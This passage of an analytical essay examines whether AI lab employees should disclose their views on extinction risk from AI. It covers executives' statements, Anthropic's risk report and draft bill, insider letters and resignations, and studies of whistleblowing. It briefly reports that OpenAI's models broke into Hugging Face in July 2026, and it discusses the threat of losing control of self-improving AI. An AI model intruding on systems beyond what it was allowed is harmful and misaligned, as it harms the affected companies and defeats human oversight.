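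Some well-informed people at the labs, including senior ones, think there is a substantial chance that AI will kill everyone. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they make up 5% of the staff or 80%.

### What the companies have published

Company leaders have been fairly open about the risk of extinction in interviews and essays. Besides the remarks quoted earlier from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Altman wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay called "An Alien Mind" that AI's current pace of progress could lead to systems that improve themselves. Nolan reports that Pachocki called a race to build such systems risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company. Six days later Amodei argued in an essay that companies "must slow the pace" at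 which they make models more capable, and Altman quickly agreed.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was blunter when he joined its board that month. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". After that, it would be hard for the company's spokesman to call the risk remote.

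Executives have also been more reassuring. According to Nolan, leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. Both companies also hope that powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. But Marks said that researchers only have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

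#### Anthropic's risk report and its prospectus

Anthropic publishes risk reports that make specific claims about its models. METR, an independent evaluator that had seen some of the company's internal data, reviewed the August 2026 report and concluded in November that it understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

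This matters to outsiders because Hubinger fears AI that helps build better AI. The faster that happens, the less time governments have to respond. But readers can't check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could help other developers go faster.

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended S-1, the prospectus for its share sale, that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. This brings the company partly towards METR's position, since it now accepts that the policy applies, but the two still disagree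 about how much AI has already sped up the research.

A prospectus is useful for an employee to check, because the company has to state its position to investors in writing. But a warning about catastrophe in the risk section is weak evidence of what executives believe, because companies tend to list every danger that might later upset investors, including ones they think will never happen. A threshold is more informative because the company has to decide whether it has been crossed. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares, but Nolan reported in September that its plans had slipped towards 2027.

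#### What Anthropic asked legislators for

Anthropic presents itself as the lab that takes the risks seriously and wants regulation. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin contrasts this with a draft federal bill that he says the company quietly circulated. As he describes the leaked text, the government could halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single federal court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order would expire after 45 days.

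The bill would also stop states from requiring labs to publish their safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin thinks it's unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would be enough for a stop order, because the bill refers to "present or impending" risks. He wants outsiders to put more pressure on the labs, so he isn't a neutral reader. Anthropic could reasonably argue that a government's power to shut down a company needs some check. But if many Anthropic staff put the danger at about 10% and nobody can say when it will arrive, a law that requires an imminent and specific threat might never apply to it.

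### Do executives soften their views in public?

Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people "express fear privately". He also said both companies were downplaying the potential power of what they were building, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

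Some evidence supports this. A New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times, quotes an Anthropic employee who reacted to Coxon in a company chat by writing "It's what we've all been saying" and adding that it was "just public-facing now". These messages show that staff had been talking this way among themselves, but not that any executive had. Marks's claim about senior staff also fits Coxon's account, though Marks didn't accuse anyone of hiding their views.

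One executive's private remark has become public, and it doesn't help Coxon's case because it is close to what he said publicly. Two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting said Altman told employees that the company was willing to slow down alongside rival labs, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. He had taken a similar position in public when he agreed with Amodei's essay.

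Proving the charge would require showing that an executive answered the same question differently in public and in private at about the same time. For example, she might have written to colleagues in August that she saw a 30% chance of extinction within ten years, then told a reporter in September that it was under 1%. Testimony from several people who had separately heard her give the higher figure would be weaker evidence than the message, but still useful. A remark like "this scares me" would prove very little, because people can be scared of a 1% risk.

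Private remarks aren't always more sincere than public ones. People exaggerate over dinner, and an executive among worried staff may want to show that she shares their fears. She might also tell colleagues that she is terrified and tell a reporter that the risk is "serious" while her estimate of the risk stays the same. Changing her tone for a different audience isn't necessarily deceptive, but it becomes so if she knows the reporter will take "serious" to mean a small fraction of her estimate and doesn't correct him.

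Coxon's charge about the companies' power is easier to investigate. A lab's internal test results are dated, so a regulator could compare them with the company's public statements from the same week. Even on this subject, the companies have disclosed a good deal. OpenAI told reporters in September that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model at the time.

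### The charge that companies exaggerate

Critics instead accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Axios reported that, because Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares, many people saw it as either a "nightmare communications gaffe" or a "calculated dose of fear marketing". In one of the frominside.ai videos, Mary Phuong of DeepMind encourages viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

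The critics have some evidence. Portfolio reports that the median member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. The gap could exist because lab heads exaggerate, or because they have seen models that most experts haven't. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed favours the second explanation, at least for that company.

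More generally, O'Donovan and colleagues think people should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology while having a political or financial stake in it. They also cite sociological research predicting that the people closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than those one step removed. That uncertainty needn't make insiders less afraid, since being unsure whether a technology is safe is a good reason to worry about it.

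Marketing seems a poor explanation for what individual employees have said. Telling customers that your employer has no plan for controlling its future products is unlikely to help sell them. Coxon gave up valuable shares when he resigned. Axios says its reporters had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, who had sounded increasingly frightened. In 2022, academics, who had no Anthropic shares to sell, gave AI a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similar. All this is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but not that it is accurate, and a company can still profit from its employees' sincere fears.

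The theory that labs want regulation for their own benefit also needs adjusting. If Wiblin describes Anthropic's draft bill correctly, it would have made it hard to stop any frontier lab, which would protect Anthropic from the government more than from its competitors. So the company might gain people's trust by sounding worried about AI risks while trying to limit what officials could do about them.

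If the critics are right, employees may have a duty to say so. A public account is a gross mischaracterisation if it seriously misleads people, whether it overstates or understates the risk. Suppose an employee thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million and knows that her chief executive agrees, then hears him tell a senator that it is 25%. She has the same kind of reason to correct him as the researcher who hears the risk called "remote". His exaggeration might lead somebody to decide not to have children.

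### Testing five real statements

Whether a statement grossly mischaracterises AI risk depends on how far it departs from what insiders believe, how much that gap matters to listeners, and whether the speaker knows about it. Five of the statements described above differ considerably on these tests.

#### Amodei's 25%

Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's, and nobody has shown that he privately believes something worse. Listeners clearly care about the number, but there's no sign that it misleads them about his views. The main problem is that "really, really badly" is vague. It could include disasters that most people would survive, so nobody can tell from the two figures whether Amodei is more worried than the head of his alignment science team.

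#### "The risk from present models is low"

Hubinger was being honest, because he had just given his view of the next decade as well. But a careful speaker would say whether "present models" includes unreleased ones, since staff have told Mills that they fear their companies' unreleased models. The public will probably assume that the phrase means the models they can use, while someone at the company might include the ones it is still testing.

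#### "More capable models behave better"

When executives say that more powerful models follow users' intentions better most of the time, they may well be right. But a catastrophe would come from the other times. If a new model goes wrong half as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is five times greater:

0.5 × 10 = 5

The claim could therefore lead people to think that faster progress makes them safer. That is an important mistake, and executives know enough to avoid encouraging it, as Pachocki showed when he said publicly that racing was risky. Others at the labs have also described the failures in detail. Executives who leave this out give a one-sided account, but it's hard to call that a gross mischaracterisation when their own colleagues keep publishing the other side.

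#### The August risk report

Anthropic's August report comes closest to being a gross mischaracterisation of the risk. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration of AI research, which affects how urgently a government should act. But there is no proof that Anthropic knew it was understated. The company may have read the data more cautiously than METR did, and METR made its estimate later, when more evidence was available. METR had also criticised Anthropic's February report for drawing conclusions that its evidence didn't support, which suggests that weak reasoning is at least as likely an explanation as concealment.

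An employee could settle this with evidence that no outsider could get. She might have seen an August draft with a higher estimate, and an email asking someone to lower it before publication. Or she might have sat in the meetings and heard everyone sincerely argue for the lower estimate, in which case she could clear her colleagues of dishonesty.

#### Support for regulation

The difference between Anthropic's public support for regulation and its draft bill is large, if Wiblin's account is fair. Voters who trust the company to ask for effective laws would want to know about it, and the company knew what it had circulated. But the difference concerns Anthropic's policies, not the size of the danger, so it doesn't fit the definition of a gross mischaracterisation of risk. It may be just as important to disclose, because someone who knows that AI might kill her has less reason to act if she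 is wrongly told that the company is asking the government to prevent it.

The public evidence doesn't prove that a lab grossly misled people about the risk in any of the five cases. An employee with better evidence might reasonably disagree, particularly about the August report.

### What there is left to disclose

An employee adds little by repeating a warning her chief executive has already given, but she can add more by being specific. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence was arguably more useful than his 10% estimate, which is partly guesswork. An alignment researcher is in a good position to know whether her company has such a plan, and she can say that it doesn't without revealing how any model works.

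Staff could also help the public find out how common these views are. A lab could anonymously survey all its employees on how likely they think AI is to cause human extinction within ten years, and publish the answers by seniority. This would test Marks's claim directly, without relying on whoever agrees to appear in a video. If the lab refused, employees might organise the survey themselves, though, like AIWI, they would have trouble showing that only employees had answered.

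The evidence about accelerating research is harder to disclose. Anthropic says that publishing the redacted material could speed up other developers, and an employee who fears a race has good reason to take that concern seriously. She could say she thinks the published report understates the acceleration, without releasing the data. She might do better to give the data to a regulator who could keep it confidential.

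The public may know even less about what companies do than about what they believe. Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release, according to a Financial Times report cited by Gaydio. The company may have had a good reason, but people who have only read Amodei's call for a slower pace would probably be surprised. An employee might know the reason, and whether the company's safety staff had objected.

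Insiders can also challenge companies' explanations for carrying on. Amodei and Altman both talk about slowing down together with their rivals. According to SMARTmania, Irving thinks they exaggerate the coordination problem, since a company could simply stop on its own. An employee may know whether her lab ever seriously considered stopping alone, what its executives thought would happen, and why they decided against it.

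The public could also learn from employees who think the danger is slight. If most of the staff at a lab privately put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand, the interviews and resignation letters have given the public a badly distorted picture of what people there believe. Those employees have little reason to resign in protest, and a website looking for people worried about AI is unlikely to call them.

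## Insiders who went public from 2024 to 2026

Most of the insiders who went public between 2024 and 2026 think the danger is serious. Some resigned, some signed letters and a few testified. They mainly disclosed their beliefs, but the disclosure that most clearly changed a company's behaviour was a fact about a contract.

### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreement

Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, specialising in forecasting. In April 2024 he announced on the forum LessWrong that he had resigned because he thought the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build AGI. On 11 May he added that he had refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. According to AIWI, the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

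His comment revealed that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them even to mention it existed. Anyone who refused could lose vested shares. More than 500 people may have signed, and none of them could warn the next departing employee. Kokotajlo could, although he still had to keep the company's technical secrets.

Six days later Vox published an investigation of the agreements by the journalist Kelsey Piper. Altman announced the next day that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and the company said in a memo that it never had. OpenAI also promised to release most former employees from the clause and to drop it from its standard exit agreement.

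According to some accounts, Kokotajlo forfeited nearly $2 million. If the memo is right, he risked the money but kept it. When he refused to sign, he couldn't have known he would keep it, so he was willing to give up much more than he did.

Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements let the company take back shares. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

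### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. Five still worked at one of the two companies, and of those five only Neel Nanda of DeepMind signed openly. They asked AI companies to:

1. stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop using vested pay to punish critics;
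2. give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets; and
4. not retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. This is close to De George's rule about trying internal channels, except that the company must first provide an adequate channel.

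Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, writes in *The Open Letter* that he was disappointed because he had expected an account of the dangers and instead read about contracts. He thought the signatories should start by speaking up themselves, even if they lost everything, reasoning that clever people can always write books.

He has a point about beliefs. The signatories listed risks ranging from inequality to human extinction in a single sentence and didn't say how likely they thought any of them were. They could have done so without revealing a secret. But they were also asking for a safe way to disclose facts. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and the prospect of writing a book might not reassure someone whose employer could sue her.

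The named signatories did not have to leave the industry either. Nanda now leads a team at DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both left OpenAI, later joined Anthropic. The six anonymous signatories may have had more to fear, and the public does not know how they have fared.

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. Google didn't answer reporters' questions. Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* predicted the letter would be as ineffective as earlier attempts to slow AI down, though these signatories had asked for protection rather than a slowdown.

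The companies granted part of the first demand, but not because of the letter. OpenAI had promised in May to drop its non-disparagement clause, and Anthropic later said it had been removing similar terms since 1 June, three days before the letter appeared. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers in May 2025. The letter may have contributed to these later changes, but by then legislators had also read the Vox story, and OpenAI whistleblowers had complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

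### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until he resigned in February 2026. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation*. He published the letter he had sent to his team. In it, he warned that "the world is in peril" and wrote that he had often seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

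Sharma didn't estimate the danger or give an example of Anthropic acting against its values. Readers learned that a well-placed person was troubled, but couldn't tell whether he feared extinction, disliked a particular decision or wanted a different life. Anthropic thanked him for his work and told CNN that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards. The correction was fair, but it made his warning easier to dismiss, and he had given readers no facts they could judge without relying on his position.

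Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, gave the public much more information when she resigned the same week. In a *New York Times* essay, she objected to the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT because people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs without expecting anyone to exploit what they said. Readers could understand her objection and decide whether they agreed. But she was warning about manipulation, which is easier to describe in a newspaper than a loss of control that hasn't happened.

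### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted to make a slowdown possible but didn't call for one yet.

Reports give different numbers of signatories because people kept signing. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries from the day of publication, 267 of them anonymous. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), puts the total at 1,224 a day later. The software developer Simon Willison then reported 1,324 on his weblog and named Ilya Sutskever among the signatories. Congressman Gottheimer cited more than 1,300 when he announced his support on 4 August (*STATEMENT*, 2026). Some accounts say nearly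 1,400, which is plausible if people kept signing but hard to trace to a dated count.

By the first evening about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and DeepMind. These are rough estimates based on LinkedIn employee counts.

Anthropic supported the letter. OpenAI agreed that the world might need to pace AI at some point, and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) reported that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta declined to comment. Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

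Signing probably carried little risk for most people, at least at Anthropic, where the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signed. His signature led to an obvious complaint. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." The signatories had already argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

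Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute welcomed the letter but thought it played down the danger. The letter opens with the statement that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge's chance of collapse is small or very large, and begin their joint statement by saying the bridge could greatly improve commutes. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but thought a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures.

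A joint statement can understate what its signatories believe. In September, Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that many lab employees "desperately want to slow down" and that he and others had meant the letter to express this. Yet Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). He preferred a planned slowdown to one that governments improvised in a panic. The letter gave the public good evidence that these employees wanted the option of slowing down, but little evidence of how soon each one expected to need it.

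### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon signed the July letter too. Six weeks later he resigned from Anthropic and announced it on the social network X.

He posted late on Tuesday 8 September, US time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Nolan dated the announcement to Monday, which seems to be a mistake, since Forlini and the Associated Press both give Tuesday. The Turkish outlet Harici dates its copy of the post 9 September, probably because of the time difference.

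Coxon, 27, had researched pre-training for three years, the last four months at Anthropic, so he had seen how two leading labs build their models. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Calcalist's *“Gambling with our lives”* (2026) reports that he called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should launch. He thought that the summer's security incidents had made agreements between American labs easier to reach, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

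His charges were narrower than the headlines suggested. He objected that Anthropic had joined the race at all, which was already public knowledge, and he feared that it would have to cut corners on safety later if the race continued. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't claim the labs' safety work was fake.

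#### His shares and his audience

Anthropic's employees had to stay for six months before any of their shares vested. Coxon gave up shares he would have earned by waiting two more months, whereas Kokotajlo had risked shares he already owned. Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had also attacked that company, so he could lose money there too if his warning succeeded. He also said he was leaving the industry.

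Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the post reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios counted 115 million views on Wednesday, and Forlini more than 150 million on Thursday. One person can view a post several times, so fewer people than that will have read it, but the audience was still enormous for a little-known engineer.

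#### Testimony to the New York City Council

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he came voluntarily and in person. Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind researcher testified remotely under subpoena.

Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. He thought one bill's proposed requirement of a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help for a while, but that only slowing the development of the most advanced models would be enough, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. He also said that AI now writes most of the labs' code and that staff no longer check it very carefully. A regulator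 could investigate this claim about working practices, unlike most of what he wrote in his original post.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies' representatives to quantify the worst risk. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of those was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer hadn't played down the danger, but she could have given a personal estimate, as Evan Hubinger had.

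### Does a candid belief help anyone?

Other journalists shared Ian Krietzberg's complaint that Coxon had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and said fear without evidence would lead to "terrible policy". Forlini wanted emails, screenshots or the name of a project that somebody could shut down, and thought such specifics might already have brought some change if Coxon had provided them.

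Krietzberg is right that Coxon didn't expose particular wrongdoing. Coxon's post described a danger, and most of the people who saw it could do little about that danger, so the post was whistleblowing only in a loose sense. His testimony was closer to whistleblowing, because the council could pass laws.

But his warning was still useful to the public, because he had given up his shares, which made it hard to dismiss as marketing. Hubinger and Marks backed him within a day. Their replies were in some ways better evidence than his post, because both still worked for Anthropic and had more to lose by embarrassing it. The Next Web argued that Hubinger's estimate was newsworthy whether or not it was correct, because he was paid to work on the problem and was willing to give the estimate under his own name.

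Even Forlini conceded that Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for others to speak, since they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything first. Several others did speak, including Julie Steele of OpenAI, who called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch, then at DeepMind, who wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone.

Axios called the warnings impossible to validate but said Congress still needed to know about them. A senator who reads Coxon's post has good reason to ask Anthropic for its test results, but can't tell from the post what they will show.

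The former DeepMind researcher told the council he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. He said Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. His account was easier to follow up because investigators could ask Google for the document and the dates. He had already told this story in a July essay, which attracted far less attention than Coxon's post.

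### What these disclosures caused

Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei wrote that companies must slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The timing alone does not show that the resignation changed their views.

However, executives had been growing more open to a slowdown for months. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing dangerous AI work. In July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Altman said that companies might have to pace development while society adapted. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that by the end of that month the leading labs were converging on the view that AI might soon need a slowdown, but that each thought it too risky to go first. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for slowing down.

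Amodei went further in September than he had in July, when he signed a request for the tools to slow down. Coxon's resignation may have hurried him, since The Irish Times reports that AI workers urged their executives to pause in the days after it. But the same workers had been alarmed since the July hack, and Amodei may already have been writing his essay.

The July incidents also help explain why Coxon reached such a large audience. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had said much the same before. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, described a fairly ordinary resignation that happened in a very different environment. Sharma had left the same company seven months earlier and drew much less attention. That may be partly because Coxon said plainly what he feared and colleagues still at the company confirmed it, but Sharma also wrote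 before the public had heard of an AI model breaking into another company.

Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself and reported it to the police, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models were responsible. Without those disclosures, legislators would have had much less reason to believe Coxon. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes Menin as saying that whistleblowers are "why the world learned of the potential dangers of AI", which gives them too much credit.

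Some effects are easier to trace. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon when they posted, and Coxon testified because Menin asked him to. Kokotajlo's case is clearer still, because he disclosed one specific practice, a reporter, Piper, investigated it, and the only company that could end it began to do so within a day of her article. But Piper hasn't confirmed that his comment prompted her reporting. Nobody could end the race to build superintelligence that quickly, so an employee who warns about it may never find out whether she made any difference.

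### The cases nobody hears about

These cases are known because people spoke and reporters noticed, so they are a poor guide to what usually happens. OpenAI, for example, appears to have used its exit agreements from 2017, but the public heard nothing about them for seven years. Someone counting public complaints in 2023 would have found none and might have concluded that departing staff had nothing to complain about.

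About 96% of employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams hadn't signed the July letter by the first evening. Some probably think the danger is slight, and others may have been afraid to sign or may not have seen the letter in time, but the signature count doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

Failed disclosures are also easy to miss. A researcher might warn her manager, get no reply and go back to work, or post a careful resignation letter that 200 people read. Anyone who uses Coxon's 150 million views to decide whether to speak will expect far too large an audience.

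Objections that succeed privately also go unseen. If an alignment researcher persuades the press office to take the word "remote" out of a spokesman's notes before an interview, viewers hear a more honest answer but never learn that anyone objected.

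## Studies of who reports, what it costs and whether it works

Researchers have studied how often people speak up and what usually happens to them by tracing who exposed known frauds, surveying workers, and testing whether people report something wrong when given the chance. Nearly all of this research concerns misconduct that had already happened. Someone who fears a future catastrophe can use some of it, but her odds may be quite different.

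### Who exposes corporate fraud

In the best-known field study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales looked at who exposed each reported fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the 216 cases, more than any other group, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *University of Chicago researcher finds whistleblowers are best detectors of fraud* (2010). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came second with 14.5%. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), exposed 6.6%.

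Employees matter, but about five frauds in six came to light some other way. A short seller, for example, can spot suspicious figures in a company's published accounts. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model in the same way, so employees might account for a larger share of what the public learns about labs. They aren't the only source, though, since Hugging Face itself detected the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models.

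The study's 216 cases also exclude every fraud that nobody exposed, including any at companies where the whole staff kept quiet.

### What happens to people who report

Dyck and his co-authors also found that in 82% of cases where the employee's name became known, the employee claimed to have lost the job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Some employers would presumably dispute these accounts.

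*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* gives a somewhat lower figure. In its random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020, between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation (the range allows for cases with missing information). Harassment was the most common kind, followed by unjust dismissal, and at least four of the 30 received death threats. Speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57%, made little or no difference to roughly a third, and helped at least 17%. The paper also cites a 2010 study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

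These samples probably exaggerate the danger of raising a concern, because someone who tells her manager about a problem and gets it fixed never appears on a list of notable whistleblowers. Suppose 1,000 employees each raise a concern. Their companies deal with 950 of the concerns quietly and without reprisals. The other 50 employees go public, and 30 of them suffer retaliation. A study of the public cases would find a retaliation rate of 60%, but the rate among everyone who spoke up is 3%.

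Surveys of ordinary workers should avoid this problem, but their results are unstable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American nonprofit, asks people whether they have reported misconduct and what happened next. Among American workers who had reported something, 44% said in 2017 that they had suffered retaliation, and 79% said so in 2020. Actual retaliation probably did not nearly double in three years. The term can cover anything from dismissal to a missed invitation, so the rate depends heavily on what respondents count.

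Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026), a newer survey of more than 1,000 Americans, found that about 22% had seen unethical or illegal conduct at work, and a third said fear of the consequences would stop them from reporting it. The law firm that commissioned the survey represents whistleblowers, so it has an interest in the result, but even exaggerated fear keeps people quiet. More than 40% of respondents didn't know that government programmes exist to protect and reward people who report.

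### Saying and doing

People also overestimate their own courage. The psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange tested this at a Dutch university in a 2012 experiment that happens to resemble the press officer's problem. An experimenter asked each student to recommend a study of sensory deprivation to friends, after explaining that it had caused panic and hallucinations in earlier volunteers. The recommendation had to sound enthusiastic and leave out the bad effects. Students who objected could put an anonymous form in a box for the ethics committee. (The deprivation study didn't exist.)

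Of the 149 students, 114 wrote the recommendation, 21 refused and 14 reported the experimenter. The psychologists then described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. About 65% predicted they would report the experimenter, and fewer than 4% predicted they would comply.

The students had minutes to decide, whereas a lab employee can think for months and talk to her colleagues, but she also has far more to lose. Still, the result should worry anyone who justifies staying at a lab by planning to speak up if things get bad enough. She might do better to write down now what "bad enough" means and show it to a friend who will hold her to it.

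Loyalty is one reason people hesitate to report wrongdoing. Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young reported five studies on this in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (2013). People who valued fairness more than loyalty were more willing to report. Writing about the importance of one value or the other also changed people's willingness, which suggests that an employer who constantly praises loyalty could make staff less likely to report.

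It's less clear how this works at an AI lab. An employee who joined to make AI safe may feel loyal to that aim and think silence betrays it, or she may think that criticising the most careful lab helps the reckless ones. The experiments were also about reporting other people's misconduct, whereas an employee can say how dangerous she thinks the technology is without accusing a colleague.

### Rewards and anonymity

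Money makes people more likely to report, according to Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which the 30-case paper cites. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for speaking. Fraud data also support the link between money and reporting. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim part of the money recovered, and such claims are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In a 2007 draft of their paper, Dyck and colleagues reported that these rewards improved detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits.

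Lab employees usually face the opposite incentive. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Suppose an employee would lose shares worth $5 million by reporting her company. To break even at the top rate, she would need the penalty to reach about $17 million:

5,000,000 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 16,700,000

At the lowest rate, it would have to be $50 million. If she has only a forecast, there will probably be no penalty to share, even if the forecast is accurate.

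Anonymity can reduce the harm whistleblowers suffer for reporting. Only four of the 30 notable whistleblowers sought it, and two of them later lost it, but people who stay anonymous are less likely to become notable. Anonymity seems more common among AI and technology workers. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, identified 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists within about a year. One alleged that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT to identify who had seen leaked information by comparing news stories with internal messages and documents. Anonymity may not protect someone who leaks a test log that only six people have seen.

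Anonymous reporting also works better for facts than for beliefs. People can check a log without knowing who leaked it, but they have much less reason to trust a warning about extinction from an anonymous source than from a named alignment researcher.

### Reports inside the company

Most people try their own organisation first. AIWI's *AI Companies* cites 2021 SEC figures showing that three-quarters of the agency's award recipients had done so. Half of the notable whistleblowers first reported internally, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the journalist writes that his own sources usually came to the media only after official channels had failed them.

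Internal reports seem to do some good. AIWI describes a 2020 study from George Washington University that covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American listed companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. The reports may have let managers fix problems before they reached a court. But well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case the reports themselves may explain less of the difference.

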